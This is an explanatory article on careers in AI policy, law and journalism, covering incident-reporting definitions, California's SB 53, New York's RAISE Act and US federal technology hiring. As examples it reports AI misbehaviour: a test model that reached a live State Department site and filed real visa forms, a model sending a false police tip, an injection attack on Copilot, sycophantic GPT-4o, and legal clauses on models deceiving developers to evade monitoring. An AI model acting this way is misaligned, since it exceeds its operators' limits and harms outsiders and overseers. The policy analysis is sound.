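# Careers in policy, diplomacy, law and journalism for people who understand AI

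## What AI governance work consists of and where technical knowledge enters

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements, institutions and company rules that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time and which a few companies train. The people who do governance work are mostly legislative staff, civil servants, diplomats, lawyers, auditors and reporters, not engineers. Many of the questions they face have a technical part, which they either answer themselves or trust someone else to answer, often the company whose conduct is at issue.

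AI governance work consists of writing domestic rules, negotiating between states, enforcing rules and overseeing developers. Lawyers work in all four areas. Legislators and their staff write domestic rules, along with the ministry officials who turn statutes into detailed regulations. Diplomats negotiate between states, with help from technical advisers when the subject demands it. Enforcement means investigating breaches of binding rules and imposing penalties or corrections. Regulators do this, as do the export-control officers who police sales of advanced chips abroad, and prosecutors and judges once a case goes to court. Oversight means examining what developers do, with or without the power to punish them. Government testing institutes and outside auditors do this by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and journalists do it by publishing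 what they find.

Officials can oversee AI developers without a binding rule, but they need one for enforcement. This difference matters in the United States, where Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Federal officials can examine a developer and publish advice, but they have few AI-specific rules to enforce.

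### An invented rule, from news story to treaty

A hypothetical rule requires any company that trains a frontier model to report each serious incident to a national office within 15 days. At every stage of making and applying this rule, someone has to decide something that its wording leaves open.

AI governance work might start with a newspaper story about an episode like the one *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

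A reporter with this story needs to know whether anybody told the model to do it. A prompt injection, a command that an attacker hides in a web page or an email for the model to read, could have produced the same 20 applications. If so, the story is about an attacker and a weak defence; otherwise it is about a system that broke a limit its developer had set. NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, make the same distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a system that acts by itself through software tools) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. Actions that an attacker directed do not count as uninstructed. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because a recent executive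 order tells US agencies to use that term in official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

The evidence for why a model acted as it did is in the record of what it read and wrote beforehand. A reporter who cannot get or read that record has to print the company's account. Public material often has too little detail to help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The public advisories described what happened but left out the information that would show why the assistant followed those instructions.

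Suppose the story moves a legislator to act. Her staff now have to define "serious incident", and they have no standard text to copy. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their own working version covers events that caused harm and also near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. California chose something much narrower in SB 53, a law on frontier developers that LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025. An analysis written shortly before passage, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

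- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

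On the facts Hoefer gives, the visa applications fit none of these categories. No incident seems to have met the catastrophic definition yet either. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading companies have recently disclosed. The first annual report on events covered by the Californian definition should make their number clearer. It is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

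The drafter therefore has to make a technical judgment about which harmless events are early signs of harmful ones. Someone who has never watched a model fail a test has no good way to tell whether 20 stray forms are trivial or a mild version of something worse. The deception clause reflects such technical knowledge because it exempts behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Testers provoke deception on purpose, and without the exemption, finding it could trigger a report to the state, which would give developers a reason to test less.

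Other choices in the bill are not technical. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer what went wrong. Hoefer similarly notes that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is just what a plaintiff would want. Engineers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide whether the public should prefer candour or punishment. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, adds that drafters tend not to distinguish between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk building mechanisms that suit none of them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, concludes that no single discipline can resolve these problems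 and calls for work from law, political science, ethics and economics alongside computer science.

Once the bill passes, a regulator has to tell companies what a report must contain. The European Commission issued a template in November 2025 for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Whoever designs such a template needs to know which logs would show the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. For the visa forms, an investigator would want the instructions, the error that the practice page returned and the address where the model submitted the form. The investigator would also want the reasoning trace, the text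 that a model writes as it works towards an action, though it does not always match the process that produced the action. Change logs might show whether a recent update introduced the behaviour.

Rerunning an agent after an incident is a poor substitute for keeping records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, notes that agents combine tools, other agents and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants companies to document continuously because traces of the lead-up may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident.

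How long to keep these logs is also a technical question. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years where it detected violations of its usage policies. Hoefer describes another episode, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and the company detected it in late September. Internal tests may well follow different retention rules, but a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by then. The invented rule's deadline has a similar weakness. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's 15 days do, would have started in late September, some two months after the police received the tip.

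Finally, several governments agree to exchange their reports. Their diplomats need to know whether the same event would lead to a report in each country, and a technical adviser can find out by testing real cases against each definition. On a plain reading of each text, the definitions give different results for the visa forms.

| Definition | What brings an event within it | The visa forms |
|---|---|---|
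| OECD, as Ezell and colleagues quote it | AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Probably a "hazard" at most, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's limits, with or without effects on outsiders | Probably yes |
| SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | No |
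| Wei and Heim | Harm, or an event that could have caused it | Arguably, as a near miss |

Others build on the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In draft guidance on its own reporting rules, the European Commission (2025) set out to align with the OECD framework wherever possible. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 mandate instead obliges companies to report "illegal content". A treaty that required reports of "serious incidents" without defining the term could therefore collect reports of disobedient agents from one country, injuries from another and forbidden text from a third. Even in the nuclear industry, which has long experience with reporting, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors.

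### Reading a test, running one, building a model

The questions above call for different depths of technical knowledge, but most governance jobs require only enough to read a model's test report critically. A critical reader asks how many attempts the model had, whether the testers switched off safeguards that the public version has, and how hard they tried to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. If the report says that the model did not do something dangerous, the reader asks whether the model was unable to do it or the test was too weak to show that it could. Legislative staff, diplomats, journalists, most lawyers and many regulators need this skill, which does not require programming.

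Designing and running tests is a separate skill that outside auditors and staff at testing institutes need. The regulator's investigators also need it if they want to reconstruct an incident themselves. The visa episode was partly a failure of test design, since the model could reach the live internet when its practice page broke. Someone who has set up test environments would look for that gap early.

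Experience of building models matters in fewer jobs, mainly those that deal with rules about training or faults caused by it. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (their training compute), and somebody has to judge whether that threshold still identifies the most capable models. Finding the cause of a fault can be even harder. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and according to Ezell and colleagues, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. Testing institutes and expert advisers to governments have the most use for people who have built models.

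Policy posts can require less technical training than engineers expect. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, a 2024 article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites people working in Washington who said that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning can be highly sought after. The article doesn't name them and was urging readers to move into policy, so it is weak evidence about how many such jobs exist. That level of training does fit the work, though, since reading a test report takes about that much.

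Specialists often enter AI governance through temporary arrangements. A policy fellowship is a funded post, usually lasting one or two years, that places a specialist in a government office or a think tank. Nonprofits and funders concerned with severe harm from advanced AI recruit through such programmes. On a secondment, a person works in one organisation while another remains the employer or pays the salary. Think tanks study policy questions and publish proposals, but governments decide whether to carry them out. For example, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent government agency to investigate significant AI incidents and find their root causes.

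### Authority and influence

Formal authority is the power to make decisions that bind other people, as when a legislator votes on a law, a governor signs it, a regulator issues a fine or a judge issues an order. Most people who work in AI governance can only influence these decisions, through drafting, advice and publicity. This is true of nearly all the jobs that require the deepest technical knowledge.

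A draft federal bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress in October 2026 separates technical assessment from the power to act on it. According to CNA, independent evaluators would examine developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask for a halt, and a federal judge in Washington could order one. The evaluators would know the model best but would not decide whether it is released, so their finding would have to persuade Commerce officials and then a judge who may never have read a test report.

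Legislators can also amend a bill to replace a power to decide with a duty to advise. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The final version replaced that power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both versions require much the same technical judgement, but the legislature may disregard the department's recommendations.

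Wording drafted for one law can nonetheless shape others. Baker Botts observes that Anthropic's proposed federal bill, which would override some state laws, borrows language from California's recent AI laws. Opponents of regulation also influence drafting. Amendments that answered their concerns about SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But much of what is drafted has not become law so far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

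## How many technical people governments seek, and why posts stay empty

The US federal government lost thousands of technologists in 2025, and by the end of that year it was advertising for a thousand more. Most of these posts are for people who build and run government software. Few seem to involve governing AI, so the totals overstate the openings for someone who wants to write, negotiate or enforce rules for AI developers.

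### The cuts of 2025 and the hiring that followed

President Trump froze civilian hiring in January 2025, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. In February he ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Nearly 378,000 federal employees left during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to Government Accountability Office figures reproduced in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

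The administration also eliminated 18F, a team of technologists at the General Services Administration (GSA), and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. In February 2025 it dismissed probationary and short-term workers, including some Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. These fellows are established technologists who spend a year in an agency. By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, according to official workforce data cited in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

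GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the effect on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Officials in its research unit told GAO that the unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Some retired or accepted an offer to resign. The IRS dismissed others, including people with significant AI education and experience, because they were still on probation. It later rehired some of them but moved many of its remaining AI staff to other work. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its people and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

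The IRS's inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, though part of that growth came from better record-keeping. The team that oversees those uses lost more than three-quarters of its staff, counting contractors. GAO found that the IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed and had no plan to fill the gaps. The hiring freeze also stopped the agency from using a special authority to recruit data scientists directly. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to write an AI workforce plan.

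The largest attempt to rebuild is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched in December 2025. Its first cohort was supposed to put 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years. OPM director Scott Kupor said at the launch that he expected the first offers within 30 to 45 days, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*.

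Tech Force hiring took longer than planned. Agencies received the first lists of candidates in March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider* (2026). By mid-April the lists held just over 700 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In May the programme had hired about 200 people, of whom about 10 had started work. Its leader expected more than 100 to have started by June, but only about 60 had. By November about 500 engineers were at work, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach its goal.

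Older schemes are much smaller. GSA appointed 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows across 10 agencies in 2026. The US Digital Corps, another technology fellowship, graduated its largest class so far in July, as Robles reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Those graduates were finishing their fellowships, so the size of the class is weak evidence of how many posts are open now.

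### Building software and governing AI

OPM lists four kinds of Tech Force post: software engineer, data scientist, product manager and cybersecurity specialist. According to an advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal job site, a software recruit at a senior grade plans and leads software projects, deals with vendors, and uses AI tools to write documentation and find defects. None of the duties concern rules for AI developers. Kupor described the whole purpose of Tech Force as modernising government technology.

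Even advertisements that ask for AI expertise can be for this kind of work. In July 2026 OPM and the Department of War launched War Force to recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, machine learning and data systems (Jamison, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*, 2026). The example duties on USAJOBS include integrating software and modernising the systems that test and release code. The advertisement presents War Force as part of Tech Force, so the 1,000 may already include its hundreds of posts.

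The fellows' placements are more varied, but few look like AI governance. They cover passports, geothermal energy, marine fisheries and the Coast Guard's bridge programmes. Two fellows went to NIST and three to CISA's cybersecurity division. Both agencies helped write the federal guidance on AI control incidents. FedScoop's list doesn't give anyone's duties, but at most five fellows at these agencies could be working on AI incidents, and it seems unlikely that all of them are.

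The IRS's AI governance team tracks how the tax agency uses AI and helps staff comply with federal requirements. It has no power over how a company trains or releases a frontier model, so it would be a mistake to count its posts as oversight of AI developers. Someone on the team would still learn how to review an AI system and how an agency makes decisions, which could be useful in a later job at a regulator.

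None of these sources gives a total for posts that govern AI, and the Tech Force figures cannot supply one because OPM has no category for such posts. Personnel records might not help much either, because the person who drafts an incident-reporting rule could hold the title of lawyer, policy analyst or computer scientist. A proper count would have to look at duties. Legislatures, the EU's AI Office and newsrooms also recruit outside these schemes. The federal evidence supports only a ranking, with software posts in the hundreds and a handful of placements that might involve governing AI.

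Software posts can still be worth a technologist's time despite that ranking. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* cites a study in the journal *Health Affairs* of four states that received federal technical and policy help with Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers estimated that the help raised automated renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut procedural denials by 8.3 points, compared with other states. A person may reasonably prefer software work to policy work, as long as they know which one they are applying for.

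### From vacancy to first day

A manager who wants to hire a technologist first needs money and permission. An October 2025 executive order requires each agency to set up a committee that must approve every vacancy before anyone fills it. Money can be harder to get. The Energy Department wanted 10 developers from Tech Force, but budget limits cut that to one data scientist and one software engineer before the department interviewed anyone, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*.

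The next step is classification, which sets a post's occupation and pay grade. Only a certified specialist can approve the position description. The Energy official in charge used an AI tool to write hers faster but still had to wait for the specialist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) lists outdated or inaccurate position descriptions among the bottlenecks in federal hiring. AI governance posts may be especially prone to this delay, because an agency that has never had one has no old description to reuse.

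The agency then advertises the post. Applicants for most posts in the competitive service, which covers about 1.2 million federal employees, now face four essay questions. One asks how they would help carry out one or two of the president's executive orders or policy initiatives of their choice. That could put off a specialist who disagrees with the administration's AI policy, though it is unclear how many people it has deterred.

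In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of competitive job announcements open to the public relied only on a self-assessment questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources staff. This process rewards applicants who rate themselves generously, and the reviewers may not know enough to correct them. A law passed that year and a hiring plan from 2025 now require agencies to use at least one technical or alternative assessment.

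Tech Force is an example of the newer method. Applicants for the senior software posts fill in a questionnaire and take a coding test, for which they should allow at least 90 minutes. Human resources specialists then review their résumés, rejecting any longer than two pages, and those who pass go on to technical interviews. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that OPM planned to try out AI agents as interviewers on Tech Force applicants about eight months after the launch. This process is a sensible way to find programmers, but an agency would learn very little from it about whether someone can read a developer's test report and see what the testers missed. A regulator that wanted that skill would need a different assessment.

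After agencies assess candidates, they rank them, and the law gives veterans priority. In July 2026 Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, complained online that he couldn't consider civilian specialists from Tech Force until he had made offers to all the veterans on the list, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans' hiring preference comments*. He wanted people who had worked on commercial cloud services. GSA, his employer, said it "categorically and completely" disagreed with his remarks, noted that veterans were about 30% of its workforce, and put him on leave. It had reinstated him by late August, as Will reported in *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (2026). This is one manager's account, but in its quoted reply GSA objected to his opinion of the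 preference and did not dispute his description of the procedure.

Candidates who pass go onto a shared list from which several agencies can hire for up to a year. Each agency holds its own interviews and makes a tentative offer. A candidate who turns one down is not guaranteed another. The agency investigates a candidate's background only after making the offer, and some posts also require a security clearance. War Force recruits, for instance, must be eligible for Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to MeriTalk (2026).

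Nearly half the time it takes to fill a federal job comes after the candidate accepts the offer. The Federation of American Scientists put the average federal hire at 101 days, with 55 days from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 more before the person starts. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* gives almost the same average for fiscal 2023, 101.2 days, which was four days longer than two years earlier. OPM's target is 80 days. GAO, the federal audit agency, also missed that target, taking about 103 days to fill its own mission-critical posts in fiscal 2024, according to its Office of Inspector General.

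These averages predate the changes of 2025, and they cover all occupations. The Tech Force figures suggest that there is still a delay between accepting a job and starting it. In May 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development was only beginning background checks on the people it had selected. Its chief information officer praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could.

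It is harder to tell how many candidates give up at each step. The dropout rate can't be calculated from the 700 names on the lists in April and the 500 people at work in November, because OPM hires on a rolling basis and was adding new lists. A useful figure would require tracking the candidates on one list from the coding test to the first day of work and recording why people dropped out.

### Whether pay is the main obstacle

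Empty technical posts are usually blamed on low government pay, but the hiring process can also be an obstacle. Tech Force salaries were expected to run from $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*, and War Force advertised $125,776 to $197,200. In July, Waterman told cloud-security specialists that he could offer them interesting work but not more money or better benefits, and that even offering the work depended on getting the hiring process to function. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service Accepts First Employee Amid Hiring Challenges*, which reports his remarks, says that his programme wanted 15 people for two-year terms. At that point it had made an offer to one qualifying applicant and borrowed one employee from another agency.

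Many people apply at these salaries, which suggests that pay is not the main obstacle. The Energy Department had more than 100 applicants for its one software post and around 175 for its one data science post. NobleReach, a nonprofit that connects technologists with public service, received 250 applications for the 20 places in its first cohort, then 1,300 and 3,000 for the next two. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, which also recruits technologists for government, said in November 2026 that roughly 11,000 people had expressed interest through her organisation.

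These numbers need some discounting, because both organisations exist to promote public service and registering an interest commits nobody to a job that can mean a large pay cut. MeriTalk doesn't give the size of NobleReach's later cohorts, so the growth in applications may partly reflect more places. The totals also don't show how many applicants could do the work. Still, Tech Force had put more than 700 people through its screening by April, and the advertised pay cannot have put most of them off. For early-career software posts, at least, slow hiring and missing budgets look like bigger obstacles than salary.

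Anastasoff thinks that mission and working environment matter as well as pay. Her proposed test for public managers is whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Going by the averages above, the typical agency could not. Candidates good enough to have other offers are presumably the first to stop waiting, so a slow government may lose its best candidates even when many others stay on the list.

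Working conditions can also keep people away. IRS research officials told GAO that their skills gaps would be hard to close because of how the terminations had happened, because staff had to work in the office, and because former staff had found other jobs. They did not mention pay. Tech Force posts last two years, with a possible extension to four, and give no right to another federal job afterwards. That may suit someone who wants a short spell in government, but after the dismissals of 2025 it might deter a specialist with a family and a secure job. Short-term recruits can also lose months learning how an office works. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the same conference that fellows need early orientation to contribute much in the time they have.

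Pay probably matters more for senior people. Tech Force also borrows managers from technology companies, on terms that seem designed to protect what they would otherwise lose. They take unpaid leave from their employer and keep the company shares they have earned but do not yet own outright. About 15 were in the pipeline in May 2026, and OpenAI is among the companies that may nominate staff. The arrangement might be tolerable for someone modernising a benefits system, but an official who oversees AI developers while waiting for shares in one of them would have an obvious conflict of interest. A government that wants experienced people from frontier companies for that job has to compensate them another way or hire only those willing to take the loss.

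Government also recruits few new AI PhDs, who are among the most specialised talent. Of those who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went into industry, 31.59% into academia and less than 5% into government, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes all of that growth to academia. Government therefore gained little from the increase, even before the hiring freeze.

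Low pay, slow hiring or a shortage of suitable posts could each explain that, and the shares alone can't distinguish between them. The universities' gain counts against pay being the only cause, since academic jobs rarely match industry salaries either. The low share matters mainly for bodies that test frontier models, since few governance jobs require a doctorate.

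## Policy staff in legislatures and ministries

Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study, so they rely on staff to tell them what a bill would do. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *AI policy in the US government* argues that even fairly junior people can make a big difference because decision makers often defer to whoever knows the subject. That is plausible, but a staff member's knowledge affects the law only if somebody with a vote or a veto accepts it. Even legislators face this limit. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, has a master's degree in computer science and wrote clauses that few of his colleagues could have written, but the governor then replaced nearly all of his text.

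### How staff change a bill

Suppose a congressional committee holds a hearing on the invented rule that gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a staff member suggests witnesses. If every witness comes from a developer or a trade group, members will probably hear that reporting is expensive. Someone who has investigated an AI agent's failure could raise the problem of deleted logs.

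The staff member also writes questions for the legislator to ask. "Is your model safe?" is likely to get a speech in reply, while "How many days do you keep records of what your agents do in internal tests?" has a short answer that the committee can check and a drafter can use.

In the next stage, drafting, staff decide what a provision should achieve, and lawyers in the House and Senate offices of legislative counsel put it into statutory language. A lawyer whose instructions mention only "released" models may not know that developers also use unreleased models for their own work, so the staff member has to notice that the wording leaves those models out.

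Other offices, agencies and companies then ask for amendments, and the staff member has to work out which ones are harmless. For example, the 15 days could start when a company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, or when it formally determines that one did. The second version could let a company delay its report by delaying its determination, even though it looks like a minor clarification. Before the vote, the staff member summarizes all this in a page or a short conversation, explains who supports the bill, and recommends a position.

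Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes how Allison Jia, who had studied computer science, spent a ten-week summer fellowship with the Senate's homeland security committee, working on a bill about how federal agencies buy and use AI. An earlier fellow had helped organise a hearing that partly led to the bill. Jia's team consulted more than 100 companies, agencies and civil society groups. She says that when she objected to a definition, she researched it and presented her evidence, and her colleagues made the changes she thought were needed. Her account appears in an article that promotes the fellowship, and it doesn't identify the definitions. The committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

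### Choosing an office

A congressional personal office serves one member on every subject that matters to constituents, so an AI specialist there may spend much of the week on other things. Committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours considers committee posts more influential on AI policy but harder to get, and suggests starting with a member who is active on AI and moving to a committee later. It also thinks people underrate the appropriations committees, which control agency budgets. Budget limits, for example, held back the Energy Department's Tech Force hiring.

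Congress also has research services. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and analyses policy but doesn't recommend any. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies and makes recommendations, as it did on the Internal Revenue Service's AI workforce. People in these posts serve both parties and can usually stay when the majority changes, but they don't negotiate amendments or advise members how to vote.

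Ministries matter most in parliamentary systems such as the United Kingdom's, where most bills that become law start with the government. Officials develop the policy and instruct the government's drafting lawyers, and the governing party usually has the votes to pass the result. A specialist in a ministry can therefore shape a bill before any backbench legislator sees it, but the minister decides which problems to address with a bill. US departments mostly write regulations under existing laws. Political appointees set the departments' direction and leave with the president, while civil servants stay. 80,000 Hours advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy because promotion is slow.

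State agencies turn state laws into forms, guidance and reports. In 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, listed a fellowship for a mid-career AI expert at the California Department of Technology. It was to run from May 2026 to June 2027 and pay $90,000 to $110,000, well below Tech Force salaries. According to the site's AI-generated summary, the fellow would contribute to legislative reports and advise on frontier AI safety. The department recommends changes to SB 53 each year, so the fellow might well help write those recommendations.

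### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own office for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the OTA in 1972, partly because members were tired of depending on executive branch experts to judge the branch's own projects. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved the OTA's studies. For each study, staff gathered a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then wrote a report that set out options without choosing one.

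OTA produced about 750 reports. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. The report was probably one of several influences on that decision. President Reagan had recently proposed to pursue a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles when *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), by the physicist Ashton Carter, concluded that such a defence was too remote a prospect to guide public expectations or policy. Supporters of Reagan's programme attacked the report.

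Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost a little over $20 million a year and had few voters to defend it. Critics said that its reports often arrived too late for the bills they concerned and that other bodies did similar work. Some Republicans had distrusted it since the missile-defence dispute. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that established it.

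For several years afterwards, members relied on the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and lobbyists. GAO began to produce technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That year House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget left it out. GAO's team now does much of the work OTA did. A long study can't help much with a bill that changes every few weeks, so an office also needs someone on staff who can read the latest draft.

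### What Bores put into the RAISE Act

Alex Bores won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022, after nearly a decade in the technology industry, including almost five years at the data-analysis company Palantir. He told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that his background meant he "wasn't intimidated" by the subject. He sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to the major AI developers in August 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. State senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The bill appeared in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June after two sets of amendments.

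Bores's training shows most clearly in the bill's clause on knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's abilities with much less computing, so a rule based only on training compute would not cover it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview recorded about a month before the vote, Bores said the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model had startled the industry in January 2025, and the clause was in the bill by March. An adviser could have suggested it to a legislator without a technical background, but probably not so quickly.

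The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined frontier models too broadly. It included any model that a covered developer distilled from a frontier model, however little it cost. By June, the bill counted a distilled model only if its computing cost more than $5 million.

The bill still had a gap, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores, recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of one model at about $6 million. At that price, a company that made only distilled models would have had to train 17 of them before the bill applied. Bores explained this arithmetic himself, so he seems to have accepted the gap to exempt smaller companies.

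He also misspoke during the interview, repeatedly giving the compute threshold as 10^26 "parameters" (a model's weights) instead of operations. The bill used the correct unit, but the same mistake in a statute would have made the threshold useless, so even an expert sponsor needs staff to check the text.

Bores also defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, with exceptions for training, testing and legal compliance. Under a narrower definition, a company could have let a powerful unreleased model run its internal systems without having any duties under the bill. Bores told Labenz he thought more of the risk was now coming from internal use.

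### What the sponsors gave up

Bores said in the same interview that he had accepted probably 90% of the edits that industry sent him. He didn't list them, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered. Between March and June, before it voted, the legislature dropped two substantial provisions from the bill: annual independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists both among the final law's omissions, but the governor wasn't responsible for removing them.

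After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can agree on changes with its sponsors and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes the next year. Bores had described this procedure as a useful way to update definitions if the technology changed. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul instead used it to strike out the original text and substitute language nearly identical to SB 53. The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025.

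| Provision | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No separate clause |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
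| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The sponsors counted the 72-hour reporting deadline as a victory, since Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but they lost their definition of an incident. The June bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, covered a model that acted without a user's request if the episode was evidence of an increased risk of catastrophic harm. The stray visa applications might have met that test. The final law uses California's narrower categories, which exclude those applications, so New York will receive reports of the same few events as California, but sooner.

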